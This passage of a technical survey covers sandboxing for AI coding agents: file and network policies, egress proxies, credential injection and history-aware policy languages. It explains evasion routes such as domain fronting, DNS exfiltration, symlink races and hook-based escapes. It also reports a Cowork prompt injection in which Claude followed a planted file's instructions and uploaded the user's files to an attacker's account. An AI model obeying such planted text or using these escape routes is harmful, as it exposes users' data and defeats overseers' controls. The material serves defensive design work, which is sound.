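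Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with ten simple checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted host, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the basic rules work, but they do not test whether a determined attacker could find a race condition that the developers missed.

### Why a command's name is only a signal

Sandlock can report events to a function that the harness's developer writes. When the agent starts a program, the function receives the full command and can allow, refuse or log it, or tighten the policy for the rest of the run. In the example of packages and tests, the function could cut off the network when the agent starts the test runner.

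Wang and Zheng warn that matching a program's name provides a useful signal but can't contain hostile code, which can rename the program or do the same work itself. NVIDIA's AI Red Team adds in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control the processes the command then creates.

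The test-runner rule has this weakness too. Harmful code in a package may run during installation, before the rule takes effect, so the network rules for the installation step must already be tight enough. Sandlock at least lets the function grant network access only within a limit fixed at the start, and the function can also narrow access permanently. Sample code in Multikernel's kit refuses any command that contains the word `curl`, the name of a download tool, which a developer could easily mistake for a block on downloads.

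Separate steps can also have separate policies. In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, the first program reads a private file and pipes the text to a second program, which converts it to uppercase. The second program has no access to the private folder, so an attacker who takes it over sees only what comes through the pipe. Sandlock does not check the text, so a compromised first program could still send misleading data.

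### Inside an OpenShell policy

OpenShell applies the same split to a whole agent session. Its operator, the person who runs the sandbox, writes the policy in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. This simplified policy lets an agent build a Rust project and download packages:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
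  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "2000"
  run_as_group: "2000"
network_policies:
  rust_packages:
    endpoints:
      - host: static.crates.io
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/cargo/bin/cargo
```

| Part | Meaning here | Can it change during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| `filesystem_policy` | The agent can write to its working folder and `/tmp`, and can read three system folders. It can't open anything else. | No |
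| `landlock` | The sandbox must not start if it can't apply every file rule. | No |
| `process` | The agent runs under an ordinary account, never as root. | No |
| `network_policies` | `cargo` may make read-only web requests to one host. | Yes |

The first three parts are fixed because the kernel enforces them from the moment the agent starts, and a process can't remove Landlock rules once they apply. To change any of these parts, the operator must delete the sandbox and create a new one. According to NVIDIA, even the user can't change the file rules of a running sandbox. The network rules can change because the supervisor checks the current policy for each new connection.

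Loading new network rules does not always close open connections. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that if the rules for an inspected web connection change, OpenShell closes the connection before forwarding another request. It does not interrupt raw streams, such as a WebSocket (a two-way connection that stays open). An operator who needs to cut off an agent immediately should therefore stop the sandbox.

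OpenShell also checks the policy text. It rejects relative paths, paths that use `..` to reach a parent folder, and write access to the whole disk. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a set of basic Landlock rules that every sandbox must apply before it starts. These need Linux 6.2 or an equivalent. By default, if OpenShell can't apply one of the operator's own file rules, it may skip that rule and log a serious warning, which is why the example sets `hard_requirement`. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* still states that this looser default lets a sandbox start without Landlock at all, but that is out of date now that the basic rules are required.

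The `binaries` entry is harder to evade than a match on a program's name, because OpenShell identifies the program from the kernel's process records rather than from the path given in the command. It also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the program's file when it first encounters the program, and refuses access if the file later changes. But a program's permission also covers the programs it starts. A malicious build script started by `cargo` could therefore contact the package host too, although the policy limits it to read-only requests.

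### Why the policy engine sits outside

An attacker who takes over the agent's process can also interfere with any check that runs inside it, as Pirch and colleagues found with OpenClaw-type agents. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how OpenShell avoids this. A small component inside the sandbox intercepts each network request, identifies the program that made it and forwards the request to a supervisor outside. Only the supervisor decides whether to allow the request, and it also adds any credentials and opens the real connection.

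The component inside holds no credentials and can't create the tokens that prove the supervisor's identity, so an agent that took it over would gain little. OpenShell also fails closed, meaning it stops the agent when protection is missing. If the supervisor disconnects, the agent freezes. It resumes if the supervisor returns in time, and otherwise OpenShell ends the session.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier, less strict version in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox alongside the restricted agent. The supervisor now runs in its own container on Docker, in its own pod on Kubernetes, or as a host process when the agent is in a virtual machine.

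### Which files the agent can read

File policies differ in what they let an agent read by default. In Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed, the agent can read nearly anything the user has not excluded. OpenShell and Sandlock let it read only the folders on an allowlist.

If a policy lets an agent read most files, the user has to think of every secret in advance and block it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude received a malicious prompt to read `~/.aws/credentials`. An allowlist of only the project and its tools would have blocked that read without anyone having to name the file.

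Writing an allowlist requires finding out what each tool needs. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, `make` and the test tool `pytest` unmodified after giving each one its temporary folders. This is encouraging, but they have not yet studied the many less common tools. Writing an allowlist is also easier for OpenShell than for a sandbox on a laptop, because OpenShell's agents run from a prepared system image with tools in known places.

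Neither approach protects secrets inside the project, because the agent normally has to be able to read the project's files. NVIDIA's Red Team points out that a working folder often contains a `.env` file with access tokens. Developers can move such secrets elsewhere or rely on network rules to keep them from leaving.

### Where the agent can write

Coding sandboxes usually let the agent write to the project and a temporary folder. According to NVIDIA's Red Team, letting it write to the rest of the home folder is dangerous even if nothing there is secret. Commands added to `~/.zshrc` would run outside the sandbox when the user next opens a terminal. Changed settings for Git or `curl` could redirect data to another server. A fake `python` program in the user's own program folder could run in place of the real one.

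Mistakes with the office files that Cowork handles may be harder to undo than mistakes in a project under version control. Each of Cowork's three ways to share a folder leaves some risk:

| Mode | Example of a suitable task | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Summarise a folder of contracts | The agent can misuse what it reads |
| Read-write without deletion | Add monthly reports to an archive | The agent can write wrong or misleading content |
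| Read-write | Sort and clean up a downloads folder | The agent can also delete files |

The middle mode prevents one common accident, but it doesn't replace a backup. An agent that can overwrite a file can still destroy its original contents without deleting it.

### Links and path checks

Cowork resolves symbolic links to their real destinations before it checks a path. Suppose the agent may write to `/work/shop`, and `/work/shop/old` links to the user's Documents folder. Without this step, a simple text comparison would accept `/work/shop/old/notes.txt` because it begins with the permitted folder's path, even though the file is in Documents.

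Even after a link is resolved, the path can change before the sandbox uses it. Zed describes a case in which the user approves an agent's request for write access to a subfolder. If another process replaces the subfolder with a link before bubblewrap mounts it, the sandbox could get write access to the link's destination. The time available to make the swap is usually a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Zed detects the change and refuses to run the command.

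Landlock avoids much of this problem because its rules apply to folders that the sandbox has already opened rather than to the text of a path. So a link inside the project gives the agent no access to a file outside it. But the program that sets up the rules still has to open the right folders. For example, OpenShell does not follow links at the top level of the disk when it builds its basic rules.

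### Project files that other programs run

Some files inside the project can also give the agent a way out of the sandbox. For example, the developer's own Git runs hooks outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write a hook can get its code run there. For this reason, Zed's agent can't even request permission to write to `.git`.

Agent settings carry a similar risk. They can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs on certain events, and specify how to start local MCP servers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review it, and its `.claude/settings.json` file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now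 waits for the answer before it reads or runs project settings.

Those settings came from an attacker's repository, but an agent that can edit the same file could add a hook that runs in the next session. NVIDIA's Red Team wants only the user to edit configuration files, directly, with no way for agents to change them even with the user's approval. The same rule should cover files of standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`, because they can influence every later session. This is inconvenient for developers who like their agents to maintain these files, but without the rule, a single careless approval could have effects long after the task ends.

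With Landlock, a rule that makes the project writable also covers `.git`, and adding a read-only rule for `.git` doesn't remove that write access. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process can add another layer of rules, and the kernel then requires every layer to grant access. To protect `.git` this way, the new layer would have to list every writable item except `.git`, and the agent could no longer create files at the top level of the project. The same limit should apply to OpenShell, so adding `.git` to `read_only` in the example policy would probably not protect it. Codex's read-only mounts don't have this problem.

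Even with these files protected, a developer can run harmful code the agent wrote. Zed gives the example of a `build.rs` file, which runs when the developer compiles the project in a normal terminal. Some code editors also run parts of a Rust project automatically to analyse it. A sandbox can't make all of these files read-only, because editing source code is the agent's job. Developers have to review the changes first or run the project in a sandbox too.

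### Previewing changes with copy-on-write

Copy-on-write lets developers review an agent's changes before they reach the project. In Sandlock's default version, the supervisor intercepts file operations and sends every write to a separate folder. When the agent reads a file, it gets the changed copy if there is one and the original otherwise. The supervisor also merges the two sets of files in folder listings, so the project looks ordinary to the agent.

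When the command ends, Sandlock can take one of three actions:

- **Commit** merges the changes into the real project.
- **Abort** discards them.
- **Keep** leaves them in the separate folder for someone to inspect.

A dry run goes through the same process but always discards the changes and lists the files the command would have added, modified or deleted. This helps catch damage inside the project, which a boundary around the project can't prevent.

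By default, Sandlock commits a command's file changes if the command finishes without reporting an error and discards them otherwise. It would therefore commit the changes of a script that deletes the wrong folder but finishes normally. A developer who wants to review the changes can choose to keep them instead of committing or discarding them. Copy-on-write covers only files, so discarding a command's changes does not undo an email it sent or data it uploaded.

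### A file policy and four requests

Suppose a developer called Dana keeps the code for a web shop in `/home/dana/shop` and wants an agent to fix a bug in it. The following policy uses a simple notation that isn't any product's format. A "never write" line overrides a "write" line.

```text
read          /usr  /lib  /etc  /home/dana/shop
write         /home/dana/shop  /tmp
never write   /home/dana/shop/.git
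never write   /home/dana/shop/.claude
never write   /home/dana/shop/CLAUDE.md
other paths   refuse
changes       keep for review
```

The project also contains a link, `docs/old`, that points to Dana's Documents folder.

| Request | File after resolving links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `src/cart.rs` | `/home/dana/shop/src/cart.rs` | Allowed, and the change waits for review |
| A build script reads `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refused, because no line permits it |
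| A script writes `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | `/home/dana/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Refused, because "never write" takes priority |
| The agent writes `docs/old/notes.md` | `/home/dana/Documents/notes.md` | Refused, because the real file is outside the project |

All four decisions to allow or refuse are known before the agent starts, so the kernel can enforce them without a supervisor. For the last line of the policy, however, something has to redirect each write while the agent works. A private copy of the repository would serve the same purpose as redirecting the writes.

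Under this policy, the build script could still read a `.env` file in the project. The agent also can't commit its own work unless Dana protects only the Git hooks and configuration, as Claude Code and Cursor do.

### The NVIDIA Red Team's controls

NVIDIA's Red Team recommends a wider set of controls and considers three of them mandatory. Its main concern is prompt injection through repositories, pull requests, instruction files and MCP servers.

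| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Required | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the project | Required | Prevents code that persists or later runs outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Required | Protects hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run unsandboxed |
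| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks and local MCP servers |
| Use a virtual machine or similar backend | Recommended | Limits the effect of kernel bugs |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break a rule | Recommended | Stops one approval from covering later actions |
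| Add secrets to requests outside the sandbox | Recommended | Keeps the agent from holding them |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from building up |

The team based the list on its experience of attacks, and its guidance gives no measurements of how much each control helps. The ranking is reasonable for data theft, since an attacker gains little from a file the agent can't send anywhere. But it makes blocking access to secrets optional, so a single mistake in the network rules could expose everything the agent can read.

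The team also suggests sorting requests into four tiers. The first is a list, set by the organisation, of sensitive files outside the project that no user can unlock. The second lets the agent read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files. The third covers specific exceptions, such as permission to read one SSH key for a Git server. The fourth covers everything else, which the sandbox refuses unless the user approves the individual case. The SSH example fits poorly with the team's advice on secrets, because an agent that can read a key can also copy it.

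The Red Team recognises that asking every time could bring back approval fatigue, so it aims to have the first three tiers cover most of the work and keep prompts rare. NVIDIA's own product, OpenShell, is more convenient because an operator's approval of a new network destination lasts until someone deletes the sandbox. However, the Red Team says that approving once and allowing many later uses is not an adequate control.

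## Network access and credentials

An agent needs to read the project it works on, so network rules largely determine whether the project's code and secrets can leave the machine. Most agent sandboxes apply these rules in an egress proxy, a trusted relay that all outbound traffic must pass through. The proxy can also add passwords and keys to requests, so the agent can use an account without having access to its credentials.

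### One download through an egress proxy

Suppose the agent that is fixing Dana's web shop runs `cargo build`, and `cargo` needs a package from `static.crates.io`.

1. `cargo` can't connect to the internet itself, because the sandbox has no direct route there. It can reach only the proxy.
2. Environment variables give the proxy's address, so `cargo` asks the proxy for a connection to `static.crates.io` on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.
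3. The proxy compares the host and port with the allowlist.
4. If no rule permits them, the proxy refuses and `cargo` reports an error. The harness may then ask Dana to approve the new destination.
5. If a rule permits them, the proxy looks up the host's address and opens the connection.
6. `cargo` and the server set up encryption, and the proxy passes the data between them.

The environment variables in step 2 are only a convenience, because a program that ignores them has no other route to the network. In OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, no firewall rule backed up the variables, so a program that ignored them could still get through.

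Products remove the direct route in different ways, according to the documentation from Anthropic, NVIDIA and Docker:

| Product | What removes the direct route | How traffic reaches the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | Bubblewrap's isolation | Through `socat`, a small relay program |
| Claude Code on macOS | A Seatbelt profile | Through the one connection the profile leaves open |
| OpenShell on Linux | A separate network namespace | Over a virtual cable with the proxy at the other end |
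| Docker Sandboxes | The virtual machine's isolated network | The host sends all outbound TCP traffic to a proxy |

Docker runs two proxies for TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic and most other connections. Programs that follow the proxy settings use a *forward proxy*, as `cargo` does in step 2, and a *transparent proxy* intercepts connections from all other programs. Both enforce the network policy, but only the forward proxy adds credentials, so a tool that ignores the proxy settings may reach a permitted service and still fail to log in.

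### DNS, UDP and ICMP

Programs can also send data out of a sandbox without opening a TCP connection, through DNS, UDP or ICMP. They use DNS, the internet's directory of host names, to look up addresses. Most of these lookups use UDP, which sends separate packets without setting up a connection. ICMP is a protocol for network diagnostics, used by the `ping` command.

In OpenShell's network namespace, UDP and ICMP packets have no route past the proxy, and the proxy looks up host names itself. Docker's virtual machines have a fuller network, so Docker needs a rule for each protocol. It turns outbound UDP off by default, blocks ICMP, and answers DNS queries with an internal resolver that enforces the network policy.

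*CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in the CVE Program's public register of security flaws, covers Docker Sandboxes from version 0.13.0 until 0.33.0. In those versions, the allowlist applied to web traffic, but the resolver forwarded every DNS query without checking the policy. A query travels on to the server responsible for the domain, whose operator can read the name in it. A program could therefore send text out of the sandbox by hiding it in the name, without connecting to anything.

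OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a related flaw in the ICMP block. Docker applied the block when it created a sandbox's network but not when it rebuilt the network after its background service restarted. Both flaws have a medium severity score of 5.7 out of 10. Someone who tested only whether the sandbox refused an unlisted website would have missed both.

### What the proxy can read

HTTPS is web traffic encrypted with a protocol called TLS. A proxy can read the host name without decrypting the traffic. `cargo` sends the name to the forward proxy in step 2, and a program normally sends it again in the first message of the TLS handshake, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Vercel, which hosts web applications and sandboxes for untrusted code, checks this field against the policy and rejects unauthorised destinations before the program sends any data.

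Claude Code's built-in proxy also filters traffic by host name without decrypting it. Anthropic warns that this can be unreliable. Large hosting services run many websites on the same machines, so a program may name a permitted site when it connects and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy can detect the mismatch only if it decrypts the request.

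| What the proxy reads | Example of a rule it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The destination's numeric address | No connections to the office network | Which of several websites at that address the program wants |
| The host name | Only `static.crates.io` | Everything inside the encrypted connection |
| The method and path of a decrypted request | Downloads from one folder, no uploads | Whose account the program uses |
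| The headers and body of a decrypted request | Only this session's own token | Whether the data should leave at all |

### Decrypting traffic

To read a request, the proxy impersonates the server. It presents `cargo` with a certificate for `static.crates.io` that it made itself, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. `cargo` accepts the certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell creates a new authority for each sandbox at start-up and adds it to the certificate lists that tools such as Node, curl and Git use.

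Decrypting traffic at the proxy adds to the trusted computing base. The proxy handles unencrypted passwords and files, and it must parse requests that hostile code may have written. It must also check the real server's certificate, since `cargo` sees only the proxy's. Anyone who stole the signing key of the proxy's certificate authority could impersonate any website to a program that trusts that authority. OpenShell limits this risk by giving each sandbox its own authority, which the developer's browser does not trust.

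Some connections can't go through such a proxy, for example when a server requires a certificate from the client or when the program doesn't use HTTP. OpenShell's operator can exempt these destinations, but then the proxy can't check individual requests or add credentials to them. Organisations that use Claude Code can replace its built-in proxy with their own, which may decrypt traffic. If it does, tools written in Go on macOS accept the proxy's certificate only when `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` is enabled.

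Even when OpenShell decrypts a connection, it checks only the host, port and program unless the operator declares the protocol. With `protocol: rest`, it can also check each request's method (such as GET to read or POST to send) and path. GraphQL, another style of web interface, needs its own setting because only the body of a GraphQL request shows whether the request reads or deletes something.

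According to NVIDIA's guide, method and path rules default to `audit` mode, in which the proxy logs requests that break a rule but still forwards them. An operator has to set `enforce` for the proxy to block those requests. NVIDIA recommends running in `audit` first to find mistakes in the rules, but a policy left in that mode protects less than its rules suggest.

The HTTP method is also an imperfect guide to what a request does. A GET request can carry data in its path, so a read-only rule doesn't fully stop leaks to a host whose logs an attacker can read. The same rule would also block Git downloads over HTTPS, because they use POST. The paths of these POST requests end in `git-upload-pack` for downloads and `git-receive-pack` for pushes, so a proxy could let the agent download from any repository on a server but push to only one. It couldn't use the path to limit pushes to certain branches,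 because the branch name is in the request body.

### When a name points to a different address

An allowlist usually contains host names, but network packets carry IP addresses. A domain's owner decides which address its name points to and can change it at any time. Tensorlake, a company that runs sandboxes, describes a resulting race condition in which a resolver looks up a permitted name and gets a harmless address, but the name points to a forbidden machine by the time the program connects.

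The gap resembles the one between checking a system call's argument and using it, and the remedy is similar. The proxy can *pin* the address by looking up the name once, checking the result and connecting to exactly that address. Tensorlake also has its firewall recheck the addresses behind a name for every new connection, because a name that resolved to a safe address earlier may now resolve to an unsafe one.

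The most dangerous destinations are often internal. Many cloud machines can request credentials from a metadata service at `169.254.169.254`, an address that isn't reachable from the internet. After the policy allows a hostname, OpenShell also checks the IP address it resolves to. It always blocks the range containing the metadata address, as well as addresses that lead back to the same machine. It permits other private addresses only if the operator has named the exact host or listed the address range. A wildcard entry such as `*.example.com` doesn't count as naming a host.

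### Rules for individual programs

The `binaries` entries in an OpenShell policy can set which destinations each tool can reach. In an example from NVIDIA, `git` and the GitHub tool `gh` can reach GitHub, while the Python installers `pip` and `uv` can reach PyPI, the Python package registry. The agent's own program can reach neither unless the operator lists it too. A script the agent writes can't upload files to GitHub directly, even though GitHub is on the allowlist.

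Restricting which programs can reach a destination limits how the agent can use it, but the agent can still run `git` and choose its arguments. If the policy lets `git` push anywhere on GitHub, the agent can push the project to any repository for which it has credentials. The program restriction also has no effect if the operator writes a pattern such as `/**`, which matches every program.

### Who may add to the allowlist

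An organisation may want to fix the allowlist for everyone, while its developers want to add whatever a task needs. In Docker's *Organization policies*, a refusal always takes priority, and the proxy blocks anything that no rule allows. Once an organisation's policy applies to a developer, the developer's own permissions stop working but their own refusals remain in force. Suppose the organisation permits `git.example.com` and forbids `paste.example.com`:

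| Developer's own rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow `paste.example.com` | Still blocked |
| Allow `packages.example.com` | Still blocked, because the organisation doesn't permit it |
| Deny `git.example.com` | Blocked for this developer |

By default, Claude Code combines the lists of allowed domains from all levels, so developers can add domains to the organisation's list. An administrator can prevent this by turning on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. Claude Code then blocks unlisted domains without asking the developer, which also removes a source of approval fatigue.

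Vercel's sandboxes, unlike some others, have unrestricted internet access by default. Users can change the policy while a sandbox is running, and Vercel suggests downloading the necessary data first, then blocking network access before running any untrusted code.

### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

Data leaked from Claude Cowork even though its allowlist worked as intended. Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to use the model, so that host was on the list. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's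 account.

The proxy did not check whose account the request used. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only the token that Cowork issued to that virtual machine for that session. The second proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

| Request to `api.anthropic.com` | Destination check alone | With the new proxy |
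|---|---|---|
| Uses this session's token | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uses a key from another account | Allowed | Refused |
| Contains a header that enables fetching by the server | Allowed | Header blocked |

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so they couldn't do the check themselves. However, an agent that gained root access in the guest might be able to interfere with the proxy. A proxy on the host, like Docker's, could also identify which virtual machine a request came from, and root access in the guest would not extend to it.

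Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as a grant of every function that the domain offers. Permission to contact `api.anthropic.com` had included permission to upload files to anyone's Anthropic account. The same reasoning applies to other common entries:

| Entry | What the task needs | What else the entry may permit | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
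| `api.anthropic.com` | Answers from the model | Uploads to another customer's account | Accept only the session's token |
| `github.com` | Downloading code and pushing one branch | Pushes to a stranger's repository | Limit the path and the credential |
| `static.crates.io` | Package downloads | Little, since it mainly serves files | Permit only GET |

NVIDIA's guide to OpenShell warns about a similar gap. OpenShell routes model requests through a special address, `inference.local`, and adds the API key outside the sandbox. If an operator also allowlists the model provider's normal host, the agent could contact that host directly with a stolen key or one written into a file, bypassing the controls on `inference.local`.

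### A request before and after credential injection

The agent working on Dana's shop now has to open a pull request, which requires her GitHub token. With credential injection, the token stays on the host and the sandbox contains a placeholder. In Docker's *Manage credentials*, the placeholder is the text `proxy-managed`. A simplified version of the agent's request looks like this as it leaves the sandbox:

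```http
POST /repos/dana/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix cart total", "head": "fix-cart", "base": "main"}
```

The proxy on the host checks that the policy permits `api.github.com`, finds the matching token in the host's credential store and overwrites the `Authorization` header. GitHub receives this:

```http
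POST /repos/dana/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer REAL-GITHUB-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix cart total", "head": "fix-cart", "base": "main"}
```

The proxy has to decrypt a request to add a credential to it, so credential injection depends on the same kind of certificate as rules on methods and paths. Docker's proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests. It forwards unencrypted requests without the real token, which would otherwise be readable on the network.

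OpenShell also gives the agent placeholders, but it looks for them in the request and replaces each one it finds. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two separate checks. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the credential must be registered for that host, port and path. OpenShell registers a GitHub token for `api.github.com` and `github.com`, with these results:

| Where the agent sends the GitHub placeholder | Network policy | Credential check | Result |
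|---|---|---|---|
| `api.github.com` | Allows it | Passes | The proxy inserts the token and forwards the request |
| `uploads.example.com`, which the operator has allowed | Allows it | Fails | The proxy refuses and logs a security finding |
| A host that isn't on the allowlist | Refuses it | Not needed | The proxy refuses |

Without the credential check, an agent allowed to contact a file-upload service could also send it the real GitHub token. OpenShell also refuses requests with unknown or expired placeholders.

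### Where the proxy replaces a placeholder

A proxy can expose a secret to the agent by inserting it in the wrong part of a request. Docker has an experimental feature for credentials that don't fit its standard services. According to Docker's documentation in August 2026, the proxy replaced the credential's placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request, including the body. If the agent put the placeholder in a comment or file and sent it to a permitted service, the service could save the real secret where the agent could read it back.

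Docker now replaces these placeholders only in particular headers, and users can name the header that a service reads. OpenShell replaces placeholders in request bodies only if the operator turns this on for a particular service. It also replaces them in web addresses, which some services require, though servers often log these addresses.

A service may also repeat the secret in its reply, for example in an error message that lists the request's headers. For custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches the reply and masks the value, including several encoded forms. Docker warns that this can miss some secrets, such as one that the service splits across separate fields. Varlock, a secrets tool that works with Docker Sandboxes, scans replies in a similar way. OpenShell's proxy doesn't rewrite reply content, so its users depend more on the service not to repeat a secret.

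### Which secrets still enter the sandbox

Products that keep the main credentials outside the sandbox still have exceptions:

| Product | What commands in the sandbox receive | Exceptions and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Placeholders | A kit (an add-on that configures a sandbox) can choose to receive a real login token, and users can put real keys in by hand |
| OpenShell | Placeholders | Injection doesn't work on connections that the proxy can't read as HTTP |
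| Claude Cowork | A token for the session | The user's own credentials stay in the host's keychain |
| Claude Code | Any credentials in the environment variables that started it | A setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials |

Claude Code's default is the weakest of these. If a developer has set a database password as an environment variable, every sandboxed command receives it, and the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` covers only the two types of credential in the table. File restrictions don't help because the command already has the password in memory, so the network rules have to stop the command from sending it out.

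Injection also doesn't cover secrets in project files, such as `.env`, or keys that the AI agent uses through Docker's connection to the host's SSH agent.

The host's credential store needs protection as well. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file protected by ordinary file permissions. Docker can also get a secret by running a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`. It tells users to keep any helper programs for this outside folders that a sandbox can write to. An agent that could edit such a program could run its own code on the host, with the user's full rights, the next time the proxy needed the secret.

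### Misuse of a key the agent cannot read

With credential injection, the agent can use a key but can't copy it. Every request that the proxy completes has the key's full authority. If Dana's token can delete repositories, the agent can send a deletion request with `proxy-managed` in the header, and the proxy will insert the real token. But this misuse has to go through the proxy, where rules and logs apply, and it ends when the sandbox stops. A stolen copy of the token would work from anywhere until someone revoked it.

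Checking the account doesn't prevent every leak either. Docker's GitHub credential works for `gist.github.com`, a site for sharing pieces of text. An agent could publish private code there from Dana's own account, and a check like Cowork's would accept the token.

A credential with fewer permissions reduces the damage an agent can do. Docker suggests connecting the sandbox to the developer's existing GitHub token, which is quick to set up but lets the agent do everything the token permits. For private packages, Docker points to GitHub's advice to use a token with permission to read packages. Docker makes its standard service credentials available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, so users who want to limit a credential to one sandbox have to configure that themselves. In OpenShell, an operator can combine an injected token with a read-only rule, and the proxy then refuses a deletion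 request even if GitHub would accept it.

Some credentials can also be short-lived. For Amazon's cloud services, OpenShell's gateway (the control service outside the sandbox) requests temporary credentials for a role with limited permissions. The client sends these services a signature computed from the secret and the request, not the secret itself, so the proxy can't just replace a placeholder with the secret. Instead, the proxy signs the request again with the temporary credentials before forwarding it. If the temporary credentials leak, they stop working when they expire, and the gateway keeps the long-lived credentials it uses to obtain new ones.

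Dana may also need to cut the agent off without locking herself out. Cowork allows this by giving each virtual machine its own token, which has fewer permissions than the user's and which Anthropic can revoke separately. In Docker Sandboxes, removing a stored credential takes effect in running local sandboxes without a restart. However, if a sandbox has its own credential for a service and the user also has a general one, the sandbox falls back to the general one when its own is removed. Someone who deletes a narrow GitHub token to stop an agent could therefore give it a broader one. It would be safer to also revoke the token at GitHub or block the destination.

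### Whose identity the agent uses

When the proxy inserts Dana's token, GitHub attributes the request to Dana. Its records don't show whether she or the agent opened the pull request, and it can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to her. If the agent had its own credential, GitHub could record which of them acted and apply stricter rules to the agent.

Vercel lets users send a sandbox's traffic through their own proxy, and attaches a signed token to each request that identifies the team, project and sandbox it came from. The proxy can then apply different rules to different sandboxes and record which sandbox made each request. The token identifies the sandbox only to the proxy, so requests still need a credential that the destination service recognises.

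Anthropic regards it as unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity, with permissions granted separately, or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions. It thinks the answer may be a mixture of the two, which Cowork's session tokens already lean toward.

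## Tool calls and rules that depend on earlier actions

An egress proxy can check where an agent sends a request and whose token it uses, but it doesn't take earlier actions into account. File rules have the same limitation. For example, a policy might allow a push to GitHub only after the tests pass, but the push looks the same to the proxy whether they passed, failed or never ran. Similarly, a $100 daily spending limit allows two $40 payments but not a third. To enforce either rule, a sandbox has to record what the agent has done and check that record before the next action.

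Brooker (2026), in *Music To Build Agents By*, tells readers to start thinking about agent policy with Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling*. In the poem, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom keeps bringing buckets, each of which he asked for, until together they flood the house.

### Checking one operation at a time

Judging each action alone is simpler. Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon released in 2023, works this way. Its rules permit or forbid a user or agent to perform an action on a resource. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides a `permit` rule. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before it. Audits and automated analysis depend on this, but it also means that Cedar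 can't express rules about a sequence of actions.

Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies Cedar policies to scripts written by agents. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* explains that the agent writes these scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. To read a log file, a script has to call a function in Rex's own library. Rex checks the operation against the Cedar policy and makes the system call only if the policy permits it. Otherwise, the script gets an error. Where possible, Rex works with files it has already opened instead of their paths, which reduces the risk of a TOCTOU race.

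Rex suits maintenance work on a server, such as reading logs or restarting a service. It can't run `cargo build`, because a compiler isn't a Rhai script. And if the policy lets a script restart a service, it doesn't limit how many times the script can do so.

Nono, an open-source sandbox from the company nolabs, uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS like other process sandboxes, but it can give each tool call its own permissions. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, a call gets a placeholder credential and access to only the files and network endpoints it needs, and all of this expires when the call ends. Dana's test runner could then have no network access while the tool that pushes her code can reach GitHub, so malicious code in a test couldn't use the push tool's access. Separate permissions don't control the order of calls, though, so the push tool could still run before the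 tests.

### How Dogwood uses the agent's history

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that extends Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds conditions about earlier tool calls and their outcomes, which are recorded with the arguments and the caller's identity. When a new request arrives, Dogwood looks up the relevant records and passes the result to Cedar as an additional fact about the request. Cedar still evaluates one request at a time, but the facts it uses can now include, for example, that the tests passed twenty minutes ago.

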